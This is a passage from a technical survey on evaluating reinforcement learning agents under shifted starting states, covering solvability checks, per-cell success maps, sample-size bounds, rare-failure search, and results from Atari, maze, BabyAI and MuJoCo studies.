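In a deterministic environment, an agent's failure from an on-policy start points to the missing history, since the agent has reached that position before. If its policy is deterministic and memoryless, an agent that succeeds from the training start must also succeed from every state on its path, because it makes the same moves from there. An agent with a memory or a step counter may fail. For example, the "Watch the Time" agent described earlier would fail if it began halfway along its own route with the clock at zero.

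Witty and colleagues produced off-policy states of the game Amidar in three ways. They let an agent play for 100 to 900 steps and then forced it to take 10 or 20 random actions. They also took states from games played by four people and from the middle of games played by other trained agents. Relay evaluation develops this last method further. Random actions are the easiest to apply, but they often cancel out and leave the agent near its usual path, and they can end the episode before the test begins. States from other agents can be much further from that path if those agents behave differently.

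Each agent has its own S_off, because each has its own path. To compare two agents fairly, a tester should start both from the same list of states and note how many of those states lie on each agent's path.

Unreachable states are certain to be new to the agent. The agent may have visited an off-policy state while exploring during training, and a tester can't tell without the training records. An unreachable state can still look ordinary. Witty and colleagues moved Amidar's player to a random tile at the beginning of the game. The player can walk to such a tile later, but never while the enemies are still in their opening positions. In the empty five-by-five room, however, the agent can reach every square, so a random start is never unreachable.

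### Checking that the goal is within reach

The goal may be unreachable from a randomly chosen start, as it is from the position beyond the last spanner in the planning problem described earlier. It may also be too far away to reach in time, such as 120 moves away when the limit is 100 steps. Before counting a failure against the agent, the tester needs evidence that some policy could have succeeded from that start within the time limit.

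In a small deterministic grid, the backward search described earlier answers the question, since it also gives each square's shortest distance to the goal. For larger problems, *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (2025) uses a forward search that only has to try sequences of actions and observe the resulting states. If the search finds a route and the agent doesn't, the agent is at fault. But the search stops at a maximum depth, so if it finds no route, that doesn't prove none exists.

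A reference agent can show that a test start is solvable when searching for a solution would take too much computation. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, call a test start valid only if some sequence of actions passes the test. They published three "oracle" agents that other researchers can use to confirm that the failing starts in three of their tasks are solvable. Witty and colleagues trained a separate agent on each kind of altered game. The one trained on random player positions earned 90% of the reward that the ordinary agent earned in the ordinary game, so those positions were playable. But the agent trained with some enemies removed reached only 14%, although fewer enemies should make the game easier. A reference agent's failure therefore doesn't prove that a start is unsolvable, because the agent may just be poorly trained.

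People can also provide certificates. In *FailPoint-X*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) restored a simulated robot to the exact states in which its policy had begun to fail, and a human operator took over. The operator completed the task in 88.8% of attempts and retried the failures, eventually recording a solution for each of 2,400 starts. The operator had 1,800 steps, compared with 1,200 in the robot's main test, but half of the recoveries took no more than about 320 steps and 90% took no more than 740. The operator took over only from failures set aside for training, so the 384 held-out test starts have no certificates.

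A state from the middle of another agent's successful episode is known to be solvable if the rest of that episode fits within the time limit. Choosing starts this way favours states that capable agents visit and leaves out difficult but solvable states that none of them happened to enter.

Some tests don't need a certificate. *Gimitest* (2026), a testing tool, includes a check that compares an agent's results from two starts, one easier than the other. If the agent succeeds from the harder start but fails from the easier one, the failure is a bug. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the easier start has the pole closer to upright. The check found more than 100 such bugs, but it can't detect an agent that fails from both starts.

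*Debugging a Policy* (Steinmetz, Fišer and colleagues, 2022) uses bounds on the best possible cost instead of computing it exactly. If the tester knows any plan that costs less than the agent's route, the agent has a bug at that start. If the agent's cost equals a lower bound on the cost of every plan, it has no bug there. If neither condition holds, the test is inconclusive.

### Mapping the agent's success cell by cell

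The average over all starts can hide a region where the agent almost always fails. Deep statistical model checking exposes such regions by estimating a separate probability for each start. The project page *Deep Statistical Model Checking* demonstrates the method on Racetrack, a game on squared paper in which a car has to reach the goal line without hitting a wall. The car has a position and a velocity, and at each step the agent can change each of the velocity's two components by at most one.

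The researchers added a slippery road, on which each chosen acceleration fails with probability 0.2 and the car keeps its old velocity. They then proceeded as follows:

1. They fixed the trained network, so that it no longer learned and simply named an action for each state.
2. They placed the car on one cell of the track with zero velocity and simulated many episodes.
3. They estimated the probabilities of reaching the goal and of crashing, to within 0.01 at 95% confidence.
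4. They repeated this for every cell and coloured the track by the results.

On a ring-shaped track, a network trained only from the starting line first reached the goal along the bottom and then kept using that route. The map showed that training from this fixed start had left out the whole top part of the ring, which could not be seen in the learning curve.

The maps were still needed when agents trained from random starts. On a larger track, the researchers compared a network after 70,000 and after 90,000 training episodes, all from random cells. The average return and the overall probability of reaching the goal both rose slightly, but the later network had a new area near the beginning of the track where that probability was below 0.25. Choosing the network with the higher average return would have meant choosing the one with this weak spot.

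On a slippery road, even a perfect driver may crash, so starts can't be divided into solvable and unsolvable. The researchers therefore also used a complete model of the game to compute the best achievable probability of success from each cell. When they raised the chance of a failed acceleration to 0.5, the trained network matched the optimum only near the goal line. This changed the game's dynamics, so it was not a start shift. The maps also cover only stationary cars, and a network that drives well from rest on a given cell may still crash if it arrives there too fast.

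The original tool needed a formal model of the environment. *PyDSMC* (Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) removed that requirement with a package that works on any environment in the Gymnasium format. One of its examples is a MiniGrid agent that starts on a random cell and has to avoid three moving obstacles. The agent's average undiscounted return was a mediocre 0.25. The separate measures were more informative. The agent reached the goal in 49% of episodes and had no recorded collisions, and episodes lasted an average of 112 steps out of a possible 144. Gros and colleagues concluded that the agent often stood still until time ran out.

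A short calculation supports them. If every failure lasted the full 144 steps, the successes must have averaged (112.2 − 0.51 × 144)/0.49, or about 79 steps. A success after s steps earns 1 − 0.9s/144, so the average return should have been about 0.49 × 0.51 = 0.25, which matches the actual average.

### How many episodes?

Suppose each test episode draws its start independently from p_test and ends in either success or failure. Let p be the agent's true success rate over that distribution and p̂ the observed rate after n episodes. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error:

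$$\Pr\left(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives the number of episodes that is always enough:

$$n = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

With ε and δ both set to 0.05, 738 episodes are enough for an error of at most 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. An error of at most 1 point requires 18,445 episodes. The formula doesn't include the number of states, so these counts are the same for a room of 25 cells and a game with billions of states.

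The small room does not need 738 episodes. If the agent and the environment are both deterministic, 24 episodes, one from each start, give the exact success rate. In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) enlarged the grid of a taxi task to 18 by 13 cells to rule out listing every state. Where starts vary continuously, a fine sweep can approximate testing every start. For a simulated moon landing, the same researchers tested 4 million evenly spaced values of the initial push on the spacecraft. The agent failed from about 0.5% of them, and the failures were denser in some regions than in others.

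A map of a noisy environment needs many episodes for every cell. With 24 separate 95% intervals, an average of more than one could be wrong. To be 95% confident in all of them at once, the tester can replace δ with δ/24, which raises the requirement from 738 to 1,374 episodes per cell, or 32,976 in total.

A different formula applies when the agent never fails. If its true failure rate is q, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. Failure rates for which this chance is below 5% are implausible, which leaves

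$$q \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 100 episodes without a failure, the failure rate could still be 3%, and after 738 it could be 0.4%. The usual interval based on the normal distribution does not reflect this, because its width is proportional to the observed spread, which is zero if every outcome is the same. In the MiniGrid example, the normal interval for the collision rate reached its target width after 1,000 episodes and ran from 0.0 to 0.0. A thousand collision-free episodes on their own support only an upper limit of about 0.3%. PyDSMC also offers the Clopper–Pearson interval, which maintains its stated confidence level for any true rate but needed about twice as many episodes in the developers' experiments.

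### One agent or one training method?

These intervals describe a single trained agent. Another agent trained by the same method with a different random seed may settle on a different path and fail from different starts. To support a claim about the training method, the tester therefore has to test several agents and account separately for the variation between them.

Suppose the success rates of agents from different seeds have a standard deviation of σ. If a tester trains m agents and runs n independent random-start episodes with each, the standard error of the overall average is at most

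$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{m} + \frac{1}{4mn}}$$

With σ = 0.2, ten agents and 738 episodes each, this comes to 6.4 percentage points. Ten times as many episodes per agent would reduce it only to 6.3 points, but doubling the number of agents would reduce it to 4.5.

Papers often show a shaded band around a learning curve without explaining what variation it represents. Gros and colleagues also found that the curves can be misleading, because they include exploratory actions and combine results from a policy that changes during training. In their examples, the training curve mostly lay outside the confidence interval calculated from separate test episodes.

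### Searching for rare failures

Random sampling estimates the frequency of common failures well but easily misses rare ones. If the agent fails only in a region that contains one start in a thousand, 738 random starts will miss that region 48% of the time.

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) describe an extreme case, a simulated humanoid that had to stand without falling. Each episode began in a random standing pose, and the typical agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. By the 3/n rule, a tester would need around 330,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, more than it took to train the agent.

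The researchers trained a network to predict the probability of a fall from the starting pose, using records from training, when earlier versions of the agent had fallen far more often. For each test, they drew many random poses, ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted probability, and repeated this until the agent fell. This reduced the median number of episodes needed to find a fall to 33. The method depends on the finished agent failing in ways that resemble its earlier failures. Retrying the poses that had caused falls in training was simpler, but it typically took about 10,000 episodes and found no falls for one agent.

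A directed search deliberately oversamples bad starts, so its raw failure rate is far too high. To correct for this, Uesato and colleagues divided each result by how many times more often the search chose that start than the test distribution would have. If q(x) is the search's probability of choosing start x, and C is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{p_{\text{test}}(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\, C_t$$

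This needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, while random sampling needed 510,000.

*MDPFuzz* (2021) makes small changes to starting states and keeps those that lower the agent's reward or lead to unfamiliar sequences of states. It does not use a learned predictor of failure. When Mazouni and colleagues rebuilt it, it found more failures than random testing in six of seven tasks. A simpler version that ignored novelty did at least as well. They also found that the original code for one task had a bug that saved an episode's final state instead of its starting state, so later tests began from states where the episode was already over.

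Lin and colleagues tried a different kind of guidance, based on which starts look hardest to a person. In Cart Pole, for example, these are the ones with the cart and pole furthest from balance. Their method tries such starts early and spreads the rest evenly over the range. They measured the average number of tests before the first failure, over 20 repetitions:

| Task | Failures in 100,000 random tests | Random testing | MDPFuzz | Lin and colleagues' method |
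|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 226 | 492 | 2,341 | 63 |
| Lunar Lander | 164 | 533 | 616 | 70 |
| Mountain Car | 56 | 2,177 | 96 | 444 |
| Humanoid walking | 112 | 1,261 | 1,268 | 525 |

MDPFuzz did worse than random testing in Cart Pole because every successful episode there earns the same reward, so rewards can't guide the search. In Mountain Car, low rewards surround the failing region and guide the search to it. The count of 96 leaves out 2,000 preparatory episodes, though. The results don't contradict those of Mazouni and colleagues, who counted all failures within a fixed number of tests. A search that explores one failing region thoroughly can find many failures and still be slow to find the first.

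In Mountain Car, Lin and colleagues guessed that the hardest start would be near position −0.5, at the bottom of the valley, but the failures clustered around −0.3. Across eight training algorithms in three of the tasks, many failures formed solid blocks where the researchers had predicted. Others were isolated points elsewhere, which their method could find only by spreading starts evenly.

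## What have the tests shown in grid worlds, mazes and video games?

### Early history: Atari games that always began the same way

The Arcade Learning Environment, which appeared in 2013, lets researchers train agents on dozens of Atari 2600 games. In its original form, each game began in the same state, and the same actions always led to the same outcome. An agent could therefore earn a high score with an *open-loop* policy, a memorised list of actions played back without looking at the screen.

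In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) tested how far an agent can get by replaying action sequences, using an algorithm called the Brute. It keeps a tree of everything it has tried, replays the best sequence so far, and occasionally takes a random action to look for a better one. In a deterministic game, it needs to try each action only once in each situation, because the result will be the same next time. After 50 million frames, the Brute averaged 1,432 points in Space Invaders, compared with 673 for DQN, but it did much worse than DQN in Beam Rider and Freeway. In an earlier comparison under different rules, it had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

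Researchers tried to expose memorisation by varying how each test episode began. With *no-op starts*, the agent does nothing for a random number of steps between 0 and k before it takes control. With *human starts*, it takes over from a state recorded while a person was playing. Both protocols keep the rules of the game the same, so they are start shifts for an agent trained only from the ordinary opening.

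Machado and colleagues describe weaknesses in both waiting and human starts. Waiting has no effect in Freeway. In other games, waiting up to k steps produces at most k + 1 different openings, each followed by a deterministic game, so a method like the Brute can memorise a sequence of actions for each one. Human starts can be very different from the ordinary opening, but the resulting scores are hard to compare. For example, a full game of Pong offers 21 points, and an agent that takes over late can't earn them all.

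Changing the start did lower some agents' scores. Hausknecht and Stone, whose results Machado and colleagues reproduce, compared two versions of HyperNEAT, a method that evolves neural networks, on 61 games. The version that memorised its actions did significantly worse under mild disturbances, including random no-ops. A version trained with such disturbances was less affected by them but scored lower in the undisturbed games.

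Machado and colleagues proposed disturbing the whole episode instead of its beginning. With *sticky actions*, the game sometimes ignores the agent's new action a_t and repeats the previous one:

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ a_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

"Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment" set ς, the probability that the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of taking its new one, to 0.25. A memorised sequence with 20 changes of action then runs exactly as planned about once in 300 attempts (0.75²⁰).

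| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

With sticky actions, the Brute lost most of its score in every game, while DQN's score changed by at most 11%. These scores are averages over the last 100 episodes of training, so the experiment compares what each method can learn when trained with sticky actions. It doesn't test how a trained policy handles an unfamiliar state. It also isn't a start-shift test, because sticky actions change the game's dynamics rather than its starting state.

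### Small changes to the opening of Amidar

In Amidar, the player moves along a grid of 88 line segments while avoiding five enemies, and earns a reward the first time it covers each segment. Witty and colleagues rebuilt the game so that they could change one detail of the opening position at a time. They trained an agent from the game's fixed start with an improved version of DQN, and then tested five changes:

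- moving the player to a random tile, with at least one free tile between it and any enemy
- filling in one to four segments in advance
- moving one enemy up to 20 steps along its path
- removing one to four enemies
- adding a new segment to the board.

The first two tests change only the player's position or progress, so they are start shifts in the strict sense. The agent failed worst in these two. In one case, filling in a single segment cut its reward by an order of magnitude, even though this left it slightly less to do. When the researchers watched the agent play, it mostly stood still and often ended the episode without filling in any segments.

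The altered games were playable. The reference agent described earlier could play from random player positions, and an agent trained with some segments already filled earned 77% of the ordinary reward.

The failing agent's value estimates were roughly accurate in the ordinary game but consistently too high in altered games and off-policy states, and the overestimates tended to be largest where the agent did worst. The activations in the network's last layer were a better indicator of failure than these estimates. With random player positions and filled segments, the activations were far from any recorded in training.

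Witty and colleagues also found that copies of the agent saved before its training reward levelled off did slightly better in the altered games than the finished agent. This resembles PPO's decline in the corridor and maze experiments on policy confounding. Of the changes they made to training, beginning each episode with 50 random actions helped most, almost doubling the agent's reward from human starts and in the altered games.

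### Random starts in familiar mazes

The Brute uses what is on the screen only when its tree of past histories requires it, whereas a neural network responds to every frame. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues asked whether added randomness can prevent or expose overfitting in neural-network agents.

Their agents moved through small mazes, collecting two objects worth 1 point each and avoiding two worth −1 point each. Taking a key worth 0.1 points ended the episode, so the maximum score was 2.1. An agent that hadn't taken the key after 200 steps lost 1 point, and agents lost 0.01 points for each bump into a wall. Each maze, or "level", had a fixed layout and a fixed starting square.

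In the simplest levels, empty rooms of nine by nine squares, the best agents scored 2.1 in training whether they had 10 levels or 10,000. On new levels they averaged −0.1 after training on 10 levels, 1.2 after 100, 2.0 after 1,000 and 2.1 after 10,000. The researchers then made memorisation the only possible strategy by deciding at random, separately for each level, which objects were good and which were bad. Agents trained on 1,000 of these levels still averaged 2.0 in training, but −0.1 on new levels.

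Zhang and colleagues added randomness in two ways:

- **During training.** They used random starting squares, sticky actions with ς = 0.25, or both. Random starts improved scores on new levels a little, but the agents still memorised the random rewards almost perfectly. Sticky actions gave similar results. The agents also chose their actions by sampling from a probability distribution, which didn't prevent memorisation either.
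- **During testing.** They took agents trained without random starts or sticky actions and applied these disturbances to the training levels. Agents that did badly on new levels still scored well, so the disturbances didn't reveal the overfitting.

The second result is weaker evidence against random-start tests than it may seem. Moving an agent within a familiar maze tests whether it can navigate that maze. It can't show whether the agent has memorised which objects are good there, because the same objects are good wherever it starts. One agent trained on 1,000 levels with random rewards had overfitted to those levels but had also learned to navigate them. In one recorded episode, it walked from a new starting square to both good objects without difficulty.

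An agent trained on only 10 levels collected everything efficiently from its usual start in one training maze. When it started from a different square in the same maze, it stayed trapped in the bottom-right corner for all 200 steps and collected none of the five objects. It lost 1.34 points before the timeout penalty, and since each bump into a wall lost it 0.01 points, 134 of its moves were into walls. An agent trained on 10,000 levels finished in nine steps from the same square, although it skipped one of the good objects. Zhang and colleagues chose mazes that illustrated their points, so these episodes show that an agent can get stuck in this way but not how often it happens.

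Sticky actions had little effect on the 10-level agent, which earned nearly the maximum score in one episode even with ς = 0.99. Under the definition above, the game repeats the action that the agent *chose* one step earlier, so at this setting almost every action arrives one step late. If the game instead repeats the action it last *executed*, ς = 0.99 leaves any agent standing still for most of the episode, however well trained. Neither version separated the agents that could handle new mazes from those that couldn't. For these mazes, the researchers preferred random starts to sticky actions because random starts put the agent in states further from its usual path.

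### How many training starts does an agent need?

Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, varied the number of training starts. In a simulator, the random seed determines how an episode begins, so an agent trained on one seed always starts in the same state, and one trained on ten seeds starts in one of ten states. Testing such an agent on new seeds is a real start shift, because none of its training episodes began in those states.

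If G(s) is the total reward from an episode that begins in state s, the gap between training and test over N training seeds and 100 test seeds is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} G(s^{\text{train}}_i) - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{j=1}^{100} G(s^{\text{test}}_j)$$

In Acrobot, the agent has to swing a two-part pendulum above a certain height. The gap was clear with only a few training seeds and had largely closed by about ten. Every episode begins with both parts hanging down, so the starting states are probably similar, which may explain why so few seeds were enough.

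The result also depended on what the agent observed. In Cart Pole, agents that received images showed a gap, but agents that received the positions and speeds as four numbers did not, even with one training seed.

In Thrower, a simulated arm throws a ball into a box. The seed sets both the starting state and the position of the box, so a new seed also changes the goal. Agents trained on five or more seeds coped with new box positions. In a harder version with five boxes, only one of which earned a reward, a gap between training and test performance remained even with 100 training seeds. An agent trained on one seed in this version improved slightly on the test seeds early in training, then got worse as it specialised.

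They also tested starts from outside the training range by multiplying the starting state in Thrower by up to 100:

| Training seeds | Average return, ordinary starts | Average return, starts multiplied by 100 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −101.1 | −110.3 | 9.2 |
| 2 | −74.6 | −84.8 | 10.3 |
| 5 | −52.8 | −64.5 | 11.7 |
| 10 | −53.7 | −70.7 | 17.0 |
| 100 | −49.7 | −58.9 | 9.2 |

Training on more seeds raised the agent's score from both kinds of start, but the wider starts reduced its score by the same amount with 100 seeds as with one. Training on more starts from a narrow range made the agent better within that range, but there was no sign that starting outside the range lowered its score any less.

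### Moving fine-tuned agents to other rooms

In the 2018 experiments, agents learned from scratch. A more recent test began with agents that could already do part of the task. Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025), in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, used four sets of tasks from BabyAI, a collection of grid worlds in which the agent receives a written instruction such as "go to the red ball". The rooms contain keys, balls and distracting objects, with locked doors between them. A fifth task, Four Rooms, came from MiniGrid. The experiment had four stages:

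1. The researchers trained a network to imitate expert demonstrations.
2. They fine-tuned it by reinforcement learning on 50 fixed configurations, each a particular layout with a particular instruction.
3. For each configuration, they ran the original, pretrained network 100 times with extra randomness and noted every room it entered.
4. They placed each fine-tuned agent at ten random positions in each of those rooms and measured *pass@1*, the share of successes with one attempt from each position.

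The comparison covered REINFORCE, PPO and the paper's own method, polychromic PPO (Poly-PPO), each with and without a bonus for actions the agent had rarely tried. Poly-PPO scores attempts in sets of four, and a set scores well only if its attempts both succeed and visit different rooms. Each cell of the table gives the success rate from the original starts, then pass@1 from the moved starts, both in percent.

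| Method | Goto | Pickup | Synthseq | Bosslevel | Four Rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 34.2 → 30.2 | 21.4 → 15.2 | 20.2 → 20.0 | 20.6 → 23.8 | 70.4 → 65.0 |
| REINFORCE | 73.0 → 41.3 | 39.8 → 22.0 | 45.4 → 19.3 | 33.4 → 22.5 | 89.6 → 82.7 |
| REINFORCE with bonus | 73.4 → 37.1 | 56.0 → 20.5 | 47.8 → 26.2 | 36.4 → 27.6 | 92.6 → 81.5 |
| PPO | 46.2 → 21.1 | 33.4 → 12.5 | 32.2 → 16.6 | 38.8 → 26.6 | 89.2 → 15.3 |
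| PPO with bonus | 47.4 → 18.4 | 27.8 → 8.9 | 26.2 → 11.5 | 35.8 → 28.2 | 78.6 → 14.2 |
| Poly-PPO | 80.2 → 60.6 | 63.2 → 33.4 | 47.0 → 30.6 | 45.2 → 34.3 | 92.4 → 88.7 |
| Poly-PPO with bonus | 76.2 → 54.3 | 65.6 → 28.0 | 43.2 → 32.1 | 46.8 → 32.8 | 91.8 → 87.2 |

In Four Rooms, the clearest case, REINFORCE and PPO both succeeded about 89% of the time from the original starts. From the moved starts, REINFORCE succeeded 82.7% of the time and PPO only 15.3%.

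The pretrained network's results suggest that the moved starts were not simply harder. Its success rate changed by about six points at most, and in Bosslevel it rose. The test used only rooms that this network visits, which may favour it slightly. Fine-tuning with PPO improved the network's success from the original starts on all five tasks but reduced it from the moved starts on four.

Poly-PPO, with or without the bonus, had the best result from the moved starts on every task, but its success rate in Pickup still fell by almost half. The reason for its advantage is uncertain. Its training rewarded variety and also restarted some attempts from states partway through earlier ones, and Hamid and colleagues didn't test the two methods separately on moved starts. They also didn't examine why PPO collapsed in Four Rooms when REINFORCE didn't. Policy confounding is one possibility, but success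 rates alone can't distinguish it from other kinds of forgetting.

### When the start moves during training

In the grid experiment mentioned earlier, Wibowo and colleagues moved the start while the agents were still learning. The grid had 30 by 30 squares and ten obstacles, and an agent that could see only its surroundings had to find a fixed target. For the first 250 episodes, it began somewhere along the bottom side. For the remaining 150, it began along the right side. The researchers compared DQN with PPO and A2C, another on-policy method, and averaged five runs of each:

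| Method | Average success in the 50 episodes before the move | Lowest point after the move | Average over the 150 episodes after the move | Success at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 95.8% | 29.2% | 55.3% | 48.4% |
| A2C | 81.3% | 57.6% | 72.4% | 80.8% |
| PPO | 73.3% | 33.2% | 59.3% | 62.4% |

DQN was the most successful method before the start moved and the least successful at the end. A2C fell much less and almost returned to its earlier level. Without the move, DQN would have continued to improve. In an otherwise identical experiment with no move, it averaged 68.7% over all 400 episodes, compared with 52.2% here. The first 250 episodes were the same in both experiments, which implies that DQN averaged about 99% over the last 150 when the start didn't move.

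Most of this curve measures adaptation, because the agents kept learning after the move. A2C's recovery means it learned to handle the new starts within 150 episodes, but it is weak evidence about whether A2C could already handle them at episode 250.

The experiment provides little evidence about that moment. Wibowo and colleagues report an "immediate impact", the change in success rate from the last episode before the move to the first one after it, before the agent has learned anything from the new starts. But each success rate is an average over the preceding 50 episodes, so one new episode can change it by at most two percentage points in any run. DQN's average drop was exactly two points, so all five runs must have failed the first episode from the right side. For A2C and PPO, the average drop was 0.4 points, equivalent to a two-point drop in one run out of five. Five first attempts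 per method are too few to estimate a success rate, although DQN's five failures are consistent with its steep decline afterwards.

The scores also varied widely between runs, and several differences between methods were small by comparison. The researchers didn't isolate why DQN recovered so poorly. Its replay buffer may still have held many experiences from the bottom side, which would have slowed its adjustment to the new starts.

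### Did the agents fail because they were stuck?

None of these researchers reported timeouts separately from other failures. They also had different grounds for thinking that an agent could succeed from the new starts:

| Study | Change at test time | Evidence that the new starts were solvable | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machado and colleagues, on human starts | Start | A person had reached each state, but the best possible score from there was unknown | Game score |
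| Witty and colleagues | Start, enemies or board | Agents trained on random positions or filled segments earned 90% and 77% of the ordinary reward | Total reward |
| Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues | Start, dynamics or whole maze | The maze generator guaranteed a complete route in every maze | Total reward, including a timeout penalty |
| Zhang, Ballas and Pineau | Start, and in some tasks the goal | The simulator's ordinary starts are probably solvable, but the widened ones are less certain | Total reward |
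| Hamid and colleagues | Start | The researchers state that the tasks remained solvable, though not necessarily within the 100-step limit | Success rate |
| Wibowo and colleagues | Start, with learning still switched on | Ten obstacles in 900 squares are unlikely to block the way | Success rate |

The direct evidence of stuck agents therefore comes from watching individual episodes, as with the maze agent that walked into walls 134 times. In BabyAI, the success rate is the same whether a failed agent was pushing against a wall or was three steps from the goal when time ran out. In Amidar, even a separate count of timeouts could have missed the problem, because touching an enemy ends the episode. An agent that stands still is likely to be caught long before any time limit, and its episode would be logged as a collision.

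## What have the tests shown in simulated bodies and robots?

A displaced agent in a maze can push against a wall until the tester stops it, but a simulated walker usually fails much sooner because most walking environments end the episode as soon as it loses its balance. The early experiments, from 2017 to 2023, put walking and hopping bodies into unfamiliar poses. Work from 2025 and 2026 tests robot arms controlled by large neural networks, some of which now cope almost perfectly with a changed starting pose.

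### Walkers that could not get up

In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) trained six simulated bodies on standard tasks with nearly fixed starting poses. The walker walked well if it began upright and close to its usual stride, but a small push made it fall, and it couldn't get up. The swimmer couldn't turn back after a change of heading. Rajeswaran and colleagues called the resulting policies "trajectory-centric" because they work well only in the narrow range of states that the agent tends to visit during training.

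They then redesigned the tasks. Some of the walker's training episodes began with it lying on the ground. That alone would not have taught it to stand, because the standard rules end an episode when the body falls. The researchers therefore removed those rules and gave the walker this reward at each step:

$$v_x - 3\,|p_z - p_z^{\text{des}}|^2 - 0.1\,|a|^2$$

Here v_x is the walker's forward speed, p_z is the height of its torso, p_z^des is the desired height and a is the action, so lying down lowers the reward. The walker learned to get up and walk on. Even a linear policy, which computes each motor command as a weighted sum of the observations, could do this, although it walked less efficiently. The original failure was therefore not caused by a policy with too little capacity.

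To test robustness, researchers pushed the walker and the hopper for half a second and measured how far each travelled. No agent had been pushed in training, and those trained from varied starting states did best. Every test episode began in the same state, but a push, like a changed start, moves the body into states off its usual path.

### How far can the starting pose change?

Reda and colleagues, whose agents mostly learned more slowly from wide starts, also tested narrowly trained agents on wider ones. If a joint can turn between θ_min and θ_max, its starting angle came from the uniform distribution between κθ_min and κθ_max. A κ of 0 is the narrow start, and a κ of 1 covers the joint's full range. The scores are average returns:

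| Body | κ in the test | Trained and tested on narrow starts | Trained on narrow starts, tested at this κ | Trained and tested at this κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | 0.3 | 2,459 | 644 | 2,359 |
| Walker2D | 1 | 2,459 | 9.78 | 584.91 |
| Hopper | 0.3 | 2,300 | 761 | 1,358 |
| Ant | 1 | 3,422 | 1,647 | 3,139 |
| HalfCheetah | 1 | 2,808 | 2,118 | 2,002 |

The most dramatic result came from the two-legged Walker2D. On the widest starts, the narrowly trained agent scored 9.78 points, compared with 584.91 for an agent trained on those starts. But even the latter earned less than a quarter of the narrow-start score, so some of these poses may be impossible to recover from. The result at κ = 0.3 is easier to interpret because an agent trained there earned 96% of the narrow-start score, which shows that the poses are manageable. The narrowly trained agent earned only 27% of that agent's score.

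In HalfCheetah, the narrowly trained agent scored slightly higher on wide starts than the agent trained on them, although both scored below 2,808. Reda and colleagues note that HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant are naturally stable once they have dropped to the ground, so they quickly settle into similar states from many different starts. A displaced HalfCheetah would then soon return to states seen in training. The researchers offered this stability as the reason wide starts had little effect on training in the two bodies, but it doesn't fully explain the test results, because the narrowly trained Ant lost about half its score.

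### Relay evaluation

Random joint angles can produce poses that no agent could handle. *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (Lan, Zhang and Hsieh, 2023) avoids this problem by taking its test starts from the successful runs of independently trained agents, or "strangers". In this *relay evaluation*, a stranger controls the body for the first part of an episode, and the agent under test takes over in mid-stride.

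The test uses only *controllable* states. A state s is controllable if it appears at some step t of a trajectory with T steps and a high total reward, and

$$s_t = s, \qquad t \le T - L$$

The second condition guarantees that at least L steps remained, so some agent has already kept the body going for that long from s.

Lan and colleagues used four bodies in the MuJoCo simulator: Humanoid, the two-legged Walker2d, the one-legged Hopper and the four-legged Ant. For each body they trained ten agents with each of four methods, which makes 160 agents. The methods were PPO, two off-policy methods called SAC (soft actor-critic) and TD3, and a version of PPO hardened against disturbed observations. The test had three steps:

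1. Each agent ran 200 episodes of up to 1,000 steps, and the researchers kept the 100 with the highest returns.
2. They sampled five states from each of these, giving 500 test starts per agent.
3. They placed the other agents for the same body in those states. An agent failed if the simulator ended the episode, usually because the body had fallen, within the next 500 steps.

The table shows failure rates in percent. The first number in each cell is for agents continuing from their own states, and the second is for agents continuing from states reached by other agents trained by the same method.

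| Body | SAC | TD3 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.92 → 38.0 | 0.62 → 60.5 | 3.9 → 81.6 |
| Walker2d | 0.78 → 26.9 | 0.31 → 36.9 | 0.00 → 70.1 |
| Hopper | 0.37 → 32.6 | 0.53 → 19.8 | 0.85 → 56.5 |
| Ant | 0.63 → 2.7 | 1.1 → 10.0 | 1.0 → 3.5 |

In each of these comparisons, the two agents had the same body, task and training method, and differed only in their random seeds. On Humanoid, PPO agents still failed from 81.6% of one another's states. When SAC and TD3 agents took over from the hardened PPO agents on Humanoid, they failed 83.8% and 96.2% of the time. Failure rates also varied widely between agents. SAC's average of 38.0% had a standard deviation of 33.9 points. On Ant, whose four legs make falling unlikely, no combination of methods averaged more than 10% failures.

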